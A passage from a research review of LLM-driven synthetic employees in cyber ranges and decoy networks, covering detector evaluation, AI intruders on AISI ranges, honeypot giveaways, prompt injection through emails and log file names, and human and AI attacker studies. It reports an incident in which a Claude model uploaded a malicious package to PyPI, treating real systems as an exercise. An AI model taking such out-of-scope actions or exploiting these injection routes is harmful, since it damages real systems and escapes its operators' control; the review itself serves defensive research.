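Other shortcuts may remain. Only 11 of the company's 22 user accounts produce harmless activity, so a detector could learn to treat the other 11 as suspicious. In the example of a labelled attack, the agents' processes have names such as "splunkd_A2.exe", which a detector could memorise if the names are the same throughout the logs. The remote sessions, however, may make intruders harder to detect. Most office workers log in at their own keyboards, so an intruder's remote login would be less conspicuous among LMDG's employees than in a real office.

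Mabrouk and colleagues did not measure whether synthetic users make intruders harder to detect. They trained no detector on their dataset and did not compare its synthetic employees with real people. They report the dataset's size (944 gigabytes over 25 days) and the timing of the attack steps, but they assess its quality only by describing its design. They leave quantitative analysis to future work.

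They do report that malicious events make up less than 1% of the total, which they call realistic, but that covers a wide range. With 1,000 malicious events among 100,000 harmless ones, just under 1%, the detector from the example would catch 900 and raise 100 false alarms, for a precision of 90%. With 10 malicious events, it would catch 9 and raise the same 100 false alarms, for a precision of about 8%. The share of attacks can therefore affect how good a detector appears as much as the users' behaviour can.

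### The missing comparison

A direct test of whether model-driven users hide intruders better than scripted ones would use the same attack and detector with each kind of user. Mabrouk and colleagues had only scripted users. Yu and colleagues compared Chimera with CERT, which has different employees and different attacks, so their results cannot isolate the effect of the language model. Lamp and colleagues scored synthetic users but did not hide an attacker among them. None of these studies provides evidence that language models make an intruder harder to find than a good script would.

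A fair experiment would need at least four conditions: no users, scripted users, model-driven users and real people. Without the real people, researchers could tell which simulation was harder for the detector, but not which was about as hard as a real office. They would also have to keep the detector's threshold fixed. If they adjusted it for each condition to keep false alarms down, the noise would show up as missed attacks instead.

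Language models may have a clearer advantage where defenders read what employees write. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) sets out SOC-bench, a test for AI defenders with a network that mirrors the one in the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack. In one task, the defender must decide at regular intervals, for example every 30 minutes, whether the evidence so far points to a coordinated attack or only isolated anomalies. The evidence includes security alerts, which may be late or false, and help-desk tickets with complaints such as "Shared drive is not opening."

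Unlike a synthetic user that only generates traffic, a model-driven one could file such a ticket when its own work failed, and others could file tickets about a printer or a forgotten password on the same morning. Cai and colleagues, whose design is conceptual, do not propose using synthetic users this way, but these tickets would test a defender's judgement in a way that extra web traffic would not.

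### AI intruders in ranges without employees

Researchers now use ranges to test AI systems as attackers, but the absence of users limits what they can learn. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, has published some of the best-known results. In a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem said that one weakness of capture-the-flag challenges, the short hacking puzzles AISI had used before, was that they represented defensive monitoring poorly.

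AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI says a later version completed it in 6 of 10. The range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and there is no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI's announcement does not mention employees, real or simulated.

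*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps form nine milestones on the way to stealing data from a protected database, and that the score depends on how many milestones the model reaches. A model that scans every machine on the network as fast as it can therefore gets the same score as one that makes a few careful queries, if both reach the database.

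AISI made its next ranges harder to break into. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research, and has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, counts 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

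Zero Energy runs automated protection software on its machines, but no human or AI responds to incidents. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) also reports that the network has "no real users", which leaves open whether AISI included simulated ones.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds more opposition. Its eight ranges have 156 internal machines, 113 of which play no part in the intended attack. Some ranges have antivirus software or honeypots, and a few have an AI defender that reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. The best of six AI systems, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, completed 31.7% of the tasks that follow the first break-in. The systems could often alter their malicious files and carry on after antivirus software deleted them, but they also repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs.

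| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | AgentCyberRange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated defences | None | Protection software on the machines | Antivirus and honeypots in some ranges |
| Response to alarms | None | None | AI defender in selected ranges |
| Employees | Not mentioned | No real users | Not part of the described design |

### What these tests can and cannot establish

These results are strong evidence that an AI system can complete a long attack without human help. For Zero Energy, this conclusion applies only to an attacker who already has some access, because a configuration error gave both models more access than AISI intended. Within that limit, 23 successes in 23 completed runs leave little doubt about the conclusion. Synthetic employees browsing in the background would not have made the cryptography stronger or the servers less vulnerable.

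Employees could, however, have made the attack easier. In the LMDG scenario with the stolen hash, the intruder succeeds because an administrator has recently logged in to the right server. In another, the attack works only if a senior administrator runs a malicious file that the intruder left in a shared folder. An intruder can't use these routes in a range where nobody logs in or opens files, and can't find passwords in old emails or phish employees either. A failed attack in such a range is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Synthetic users could restore some of these routes, but only if they log in with real accounts and open real files.

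The AISI results do not show whether anyone would have noticed the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Mathur, AISI also noted that a real attacker would have to avoid or outpace detection.

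Logs from an empty range can show whether an attack sets off the fixed rules in a security product, such as a rule against a known malicious file. An attack that sets off none of them there would not set them off in a busy office either. The logs are much less useful for detectors that look for departures from normal behaviour, because a range without users has no normal behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security, so an attack of that length that began at nine in the morning would continue past midnight. An empty range has no daily pattern of activity that would make the late hours stand out.

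AgentCyberRange has the opposite bias if its defender has no employees to watch. If only the intruder ever mistypes a password, repeated failed logins identify the intruder at once. In a real office, they would often come from an employee who has just returned from holiday, and locking the account would keep that person from working for a morning. Liu and colleagues found warnings in the logs, which shows that the AI systems were noisy, but not that a defender would have picked those warnings out from all the others.

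To test whether defenders would notice an attack in time, the synthetic users must cause false alarms at a realistic rate, and a security team must work through the alarms during the attack. The test should report the time until the team first investigates a real alarm. In the earlier example, with 9 real alarms among 109, an analyst who opened them in random order would reach the first real one on the 11th try on average. At 20 alarms per eight-hour day, that takes about four and a half hours, so the analyst would catch a 15-hour attack if the alarms came early enough. With 1,000 false alarms, the analyst would reach the first real one on the 101st try on average, after five working days, long after the intruder had finished.

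## Whether intruders are fooled

Synthetic users in a decoy network have to convince intruders that they are real employees. It is unclear whether intruders would notice that the employees are software, or whether noticing would change what they do next, since an intruder who suspects a trap can still stay and look around. Synthetic users may also add nothing to decoy machines and files, which already catch intruders without them. The closest experiments each address some of these questions, but none exposed intruders to synthetic employees driven by language models.

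### What can give a synthetic user away

Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed research on honeypots that use language models and sorted the signs that expose a honeypot into four groups. In most of these honeypots, no real machine runs the intruder's commands, and a language model writes what a Linux machine might have printed. A synthetic user operates a real desktop, so only some of the signs apply to it. The last column of the table extends the groups to synthetic users, which the review does not cover.

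| Group | What exposes a honeypot | Possible counterpart in a model-driven user |
|---|---|---|
| Contents and network posture | Default settings, implausible services, an empty file system | A mailbox without history, or a job that doesn't fit the installed programs |
| Outputs and behaviour | Wrong, inconsistent or oddly timed responses | Instant replies to long emails, contradictory answers |
| Functional limits | A download that reports success but sends no traffic | A promise to phone back that nobody can keep |
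| Combined features | A classifier that weighs many weak signs together | A classifier that weighs logs, traffic and messages together |

Bridges and colleagues regard the functional limits as the hardest to overcome. A model can write a message confirming a download, but no packets leave the machine, and an intruder who controls the other end of the connection sees that nothing arrived. A synthetic accountant on a real desktop avoids this problem because its browser does download the file. But it can't answer a phone call from an intruder unless the builder has also added a voice.

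Automation software is the easiest sign to check. An intruder who takes over a desktop can list its running programs, which might include a GHOSTS client or a browser automation library. *BotSwindler* (Bowen, Prabhu and colleagues, 2010) avoided the scripting tool AutoIt partly for this reason. The paper also reports that scripts running on an infected machine sometimes failed because of the infection, and an employee who stops work just as malware arrives looks suspicious. Its simulator sends mouse and keyboard input from outside the virtual machine, as the Airbus simulator does, and tracks its progress by comparing small areas of the screen with stored pictures. Web pages took 0.64 seconds to load with these checks and 0.62 without them, a difference too small for malware to detect.

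Network traffic to an outside model service can expose the simulation. If the program that calls the service runs on the desktop, an intruder may also find the service's address, the access key and the prompt containing the persona.

Reply timing can make both honeypots and synthetic employees less convincing. A command line that takes three seconds to list a directory seems slow, and Bridges and colleagues describe timing as an unsolved problem for honeypots that rely on a model. A synthetic employee who answers a long email in three seconds is impossibly fast. The program can easily hold an email until a plausible time, but it can't delay a chat reply as long because colleagues expect an answer while they are still at the keyboard. *Network- and Device-Level Cyber Deception for Contested Environments Using RL and LLMs* (Sahu, Paul and Macwan, 2026) describes decoy controllers for power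 grids and lists irregular timing and inconsistent output among the risks. Its design includes a layer that validates the model's responses.

An intruder can look for all these signs quietly, but questioning the employees reveals more. With Anna's stolen account, the intruder can ask Ben and Carla separately why the monitors were late and compare their answers. If the reason is in neither employee's prompt, each model call may invent one, and the two are unlikely to match. A shared record of facts, such as OrgForge's, helps only if it contains the answer. The decoy's best protection is that asking questions is risky for the intruder, because in a real company Ben might find a message from Anna's account strange and walk over to her desk to check.

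### When the intruder's email becomes an instruction

Instructions in an intruder's email can change what a synthetic user does, just as text on a web page can, which is called prompt injection. If an intruder asks the synthetic user to repeat everything it has been told about its role, and the model obeys, the reply will contain the persona and reveal that the user is fake. A more harmful message might get it to reset a password or send files to an outside address.

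*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) analyses the same weakness in another part of a deception system. The decoy is a storage area on Amazon's cloud. When someone accesses it, a model-driven agent investigates using logs and writes a report for the security team. Intruders can write part of those logs, because Amazon records verbatim the file names they request and the name their software gives for itself. An intruder who suspects an automated analyst can therefore choose a file name that reads as an instruction. The agent might then adopt the intruder's version of events, report invented evidence or use its tools outside the investigation. Manivannan and Alharthi argue that a decoy increases this risk because intruders are meant to access it, and some decoys also let them write to it.

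They propose separating the fields that the cloud provider generates from those an intruder can choose. Software would shorten the intruder's text, neutralise any characters that could confuse the model about where the text ends, and put it in a marked region that the standing instructions describe as data. The code that links related events would use only a hash of the text, a scrambled value that cannot contain an instruction. Their prototype implements only a small part of this, grouping events solely by the provider's fields, and they have not tested its resistance to prompt injection. They propose planting instructions in file names, then checking whether the model acts on them or makes an unintended tool call. The planted text should still appear in the report, since it is evidence.

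Treating text only as data suits an investigator better than an employee. An investigator never needs to follow an instruction in a log, so a rule against doing so doesn't interfere with the work. But office email is full of legitimate requests, and Ben would not behave like a real colleague if he never acted on one such as "please send me the delivery schedule". The builder can ask the model to refuse harmful requests, but also has to limit the damage when it fails to.

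The most important limit is isolation. The synthetic user's machine should have no route to the organisation's real network, and the program that calls the model should run where the intruder can't reach it. The synthetic user should have access only to decoy accounts and files, so that an intruder who controls it gains nothing of value. A fixed menu of actions restricts the synthetic user further. The builder can also leave any mention of a decoy out of the prompt so that the model can't repeat it.

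A local model needs no access key or calls to an outside service, but it is just as open to injection. Bridges and colleagues report that smaller local models generally respond faster and less convincingly than the large commercial ones, and that training them for a specific task brought worthwhile gains in most studies. Local hosting also limits the cost of a denial-of-wallet attack, in which an intruder floods a honeypot with input to make its owner pay for model calls. In one study in the review, the normal rate of attacks on a honeypot already exceeded a commercial service's limits.

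A simulated employee can ignore input more plausibly than a simulated command line can, because people often leave email unanswered, while a machine should respond to every command. LIMBOSH, one of the honeypots in the review, uses a classifier to check input for injections. If a similar filter dropped a suspicious email, the employee would just seem busy. However, an intruder who sent many messages might notice that the employee ignored only those with hidden instructions.

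### BotSwindler's judges

Bowen and colleagues built BotSwindler at Columbia University to catch malware that steals passwords. Its scripted user logs in to bait accounts at Gmail, PayPal and a bank, and does ordinary things in between, such as editing a document. Separate monitors watch the accounts. A login that did not come from the simulator or the monitors means somebody has stolen and used the password.

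The researchers infected their machines with samples of Zeus, then the largest family of such malware. They got 14 alerts from 116 samples with the Gmail and PayPal accounts, and 3 alerts from 59 other samples with the bank accounts. These figures understate how often the malware stole the decoy passwords, because Zeus samples stop working when their control servers go offline and thieves may not use every password they steal. The alerts prove that some thieves accepted the passwords as genuine, but not that they looked at the simulated user's behaviour.

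Bowen and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the simulation by showing ten videos to 25 judges, who were security researchers, graduate students and professionals. The videos showed five tasks, such as sending an email or logging in to a bank, each performed once by a person and once by the simulator. The judges were right about 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

Individual scores varied widely around the average, from 0% to 90% correct. Someone guessing has about a one in a thousand chance of getting all ten wrong, so the chance that anyone in a group of 25 guessers would do so is only about 2%. The judge who scored zero may have seen a real difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Bowen and colleagues report that some judges took use of the Tab key as a sign of a person, while others took it as a sign of a program. An intruder who could compare the decoy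 with a real office might learn which interpretation was right.

The videos were also an easy test for the simulator. Each lasted less than a minute, so the judges could not see whether the simulated user's activity made sense over a whole day. They also could not ask questions. The mouse movements were recorded from a real person and replayed at a different speed.

Malware might look for unnatural typing instead. To test whether simulated typing could pass as real, Bowen and colleagues generated keystroke timings from recordings of 51 people who each typed the same password 400 times. Two classifiers gave nearly the same results on the real and generated timings. But the classifiers appear to have learned to tell the 51 typists apart, without seeing any timings labelled as generated. An attacker could train a classifier on the simulator's output, which would be a harder test.

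Bowen and colleagues argue that the simulation only has to fool programs, because criminals cannot afford to have a person watch every infected machine. The argument was strong in 2010, but language models have weakened it. Bridges and colleagues describe Beekeeper, which uses a model to analyse how realistic a honeypot is, and conclude that AI attackers could identify honeypots automatically.

### Machines simulated by a language model

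More researchers have tested simulated machines than simulated people. *LLM in the Shell* (2023) describes shelLM, an early honeypot in which a language model generates the file system and the response to each command. According to Bridges and colleagues, 12 experts tried it and often could not identify the simulated responses.

SYNAPSE, a later honeypot, uses GPT-4o to simulate a Linux terminal and a database. In a study with 18 participants, nearly 80%, presumably 14 people, found it more realistic than an equivalent honeypot with fixed responses. If the two were equally realistic, 14 or more people would choose SYNAPSE only about 1.5% of the time, so the result is probably not due to chance. But the participants compared two decoys, and they could have found one more realistic while recognising both as fake.

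In a more demanding test, four security professionals attacked LIMBOSH and a real Ubuntu server without knowing that either might be a honeypot, then rated both. Bridges and colleagues report that LIMBOSH seemed realistic to the four professionals, but that is too few people to show that it matched the real server.

In another study in the review, five graduate students judged more than 1,400 GPT-3.5 responses one at a time and found only 52% convincing. At that rate, and if the errors were independent, an intruder who typed five commands would get five convincing responses only about 4% of the time. Newer models should do better, but the same calculation applies to an intruder who reads fifty of a synthetic employee's emails.

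On the open internet, few attackers look closely enough for realism to matter. In one three-week deployment, simple scanning made up 99.2% of the activity. The remaining sessions averaged 5.83 commands on the best model-driven honeypot and 2.96 on a conventional one. Longer sessions suggest better deception, but Bridges and colleagues point out that a session may be short because the attacker spotted the honeypot or because the attack was simple.

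The reviewers divide attackers into bots with fixed scripts, autonomous AI agents and skilled humans. A bot that runs the same ten commands everywhere never opens a mailbox, so it won't notice whether the employees are real. The reviewers think skilled humans will see through a simulated machine, so deceiving them requires real machines. They recommend designing model-driven honeypots mainly for AI agents. Synthetic users on real desktops could suit both AI agents and skilled humans, since they don't depend on a simulated machine.

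### Human attackers who expect a trap

The Tularosa study is the best evidence on how suspicion affects human attackers. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed its results for 123 professional red teamers, whom organisations hire to test their networks by attacking them. Each spent a day attacking a separate copy of a network with 50 real machines. For about half the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans much like the real machines but resisted every attack. The researchers also told some participants in each group that the network might contain deception.

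The table gives results for the four groups. The first two rows are averages per person, and the last is a total for each group. EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows file sharing that worked on several of the real machines.

| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks that participants reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
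| Alerts from EternalBlue attacks on real machines | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| EternalBlue failure messages | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |

Decoys clearly slowed the attackers, and a warning did not help them. Warned participants attacked an average of 3.42 decoys, compared with 1.7 for unwarned participants, and first touched a decoy after 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think many of the warned participants went looking for the deception. One participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." Participants who had decoys but no warning often repeated the same failed attack, apparently blaming themselves or their tools, which would explain the 3,015 failure messages.

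Half the machines on these networks were decoys, and 52% of the commands that contained a machine's address referred to a decoy. That is about the share to expect if participants could not tell decoys from real machines or did not try to.

Suspicion can therefore slow an attacker down, but the study does not show what happens when an intruder discovers that a particular employee is fake. The warning was vague and came from the organisers. The decoys only answered scans, so participants had no mailboxes to read and no employees to question. The participants were also under contract for the day and had no reason to leave, whereas a real intruder can leave, as the one who erased the Honeynet Project's first decoy did.

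*The Moonraker Study*, another controlled experiment, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, placed the deception on the machines themselves. The deception prevented participants from completing a data theft and increased their confusion and surprise. This setup is closer to what an intruder meets on a synthetic user's desktop, but the experiment did not test deception by a simulated person.

### AI intruders and decoys

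In *Perry*, Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025) tested an AI intruder against decoys. Perry is a framework from Carnegie Mellon University that runs attacks and defences on emulated networks. The intruder was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, which issued commands and received their output. It made ten attempts under each of four conditions.

| Defence | Runs in which the model stole data | Share of commands directed at decoys |
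|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 2 of 10 | 0% |
| Static decoys | 0 of 10 | 92% |
| Decoy machines with fake passwords and files | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Decoy machines that raise an alert on contact | 0 of 10 | 88% |

The difference between two thefts in ten undefended runs and none in ten runs with a defence is too small to establish that decoys prevent theft. If the model succeeds 20% of the time without decoys, all ten attempts would still fail about 11% of the time. Pooling the runs from all three defences gives no thefts in 30 runs, which is stronger evidence but still depends on just two thefts in the undefended runs. If decoys had no effect, both thefts would fall among the ten undefended runs only about 6% of the time.

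The share of commands is stronger evidence because it does not depend on rare successes. The model spent about nine in ten of its commands on machines that held nothing of value. It may have mistaken them for real machines, but an agent that tries everything within reach would also spend most of its time wherever it gets stuck. Singer and colleagues call the finding an early result. Much stronger models have since appeared, but the newer AI systems that Liu and colleagues tested also repeatedly set off honeypots.

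Perry's other experiments used scripted attackers. On a network modelled on the one breached at Equifax in 2017, decoys with fake passwords and files delayed an ordinary attacker by 49%. They delayed an attacker who already knew the layout by only 2.5%, because it stole the real data before touching any decoys. No employees worked on these networks, and Singer and colleagues leave the modelling of human interactions to future work.

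### What an AI intruder concludes about its surroundings

An AI intruder's instructions can affect how it interprets its surroundings. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The prompts described a fictional exercise without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected.

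In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the output of each action in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of these outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in its reasoning after only about 1% of its actions. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. The model mistook real activity for simulated activity, the reverse of the error a decoy network is meant to cause.

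Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. When it added signs of a real system just before the model committed to the upload, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, much as before. When told directly that the host was live on the public internet, the model dropped the original plan every time, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

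An intruder model could plausibly explain away signs of a decoy in the same way if its operator had told it that the target was a real company, but Anthropic did not test this. The prompt was only part of the cause. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the latest text in the input, but only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic suspects that the model's momentum affected how it read new evidence. Another model in the incidents first concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, then realised that the systems were real and stopped.

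Any test of whether synthetic users fool an AI intruder has to include the intruder's prompt. A model told to steal a file may ignore an employee's odd replies, but it might examine them closely if told to leave at the first sign of a honeypot. An attacker can switch between these instructions by changing one sentence of the prompt.

### What employees add to decoy machines

The decoys in the Tularosa study and Perry slowed or occupied attackers without any simulated employees. Simulated employees therefore have to improve on a defence that already works, and they might do so in at least three ways.

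BotSwindler needs a simulated user because malware that records keystrokes can only steal a password if someone or something types it. But a fixed script is enough for this, and Bowen and colleagues used one.

Synthetic users could also make decoy files look used by opening them regularly. Manivannan and Alharthi list signs that might distinguish a decoy storage area from a real one, including creation dates, file sizes, naming and how often legitimate users access it. They did not test which of these signs give a decoy away, but an intruder with access records could easily notice that nobody had opened a folder of important contracts in a year. Plausible file names may matter too. In a small informal check, Manivannan and Alharthi found that decoys with obviously fake contents attracted much less interest.

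Finally, synthetic employees could spread false information. On a network inspired by the Colonial Pipeline attack, Singer and colleagues leaked a false map to the attacker that relied on knowing the layout, which slowed it by an average of 54.5%. A map attached to an email between two engineers might seem more credible than one in an otherwise empty folder, though Singer and colleagues did not test this.

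However, simulated employees make the decoy's alarms harder to interpret, because the operator has to filter out the simulator's own activity. If an intruder uses prompt injection to make a simulated employee copy a file, the simulator records the copying as the employee's work, and the operator may filter it out with the rest of that employee's activity.

A decisive test of whether synthetic users fool intruders would need two decoy networks with the same mailboxes, files and history. In one, the synthetic employees would keep working and answering email, while in the other all activity would stop when the intruder arrived. Any difference in how long intruders stayed or how much they revealed would then come from the activity. If 50% of intruders stayed all day in the idle network and 70% in the active one, researchers would need about 93 intruders per network for an 80% chance of detecting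 the difference at the 5% significance level. The Tularosa study had about 30 people in each group.

AI intruders make such numbers practical. Bridges and colleagues propose a platform on which AI attackers and honeypots would face each other repeatedly. The results might not apply to people, however. A human intruder who has worked in an office knows what a normal workday looks like and may be suspicious of a quiet afternoon that an AI agent would ignore.
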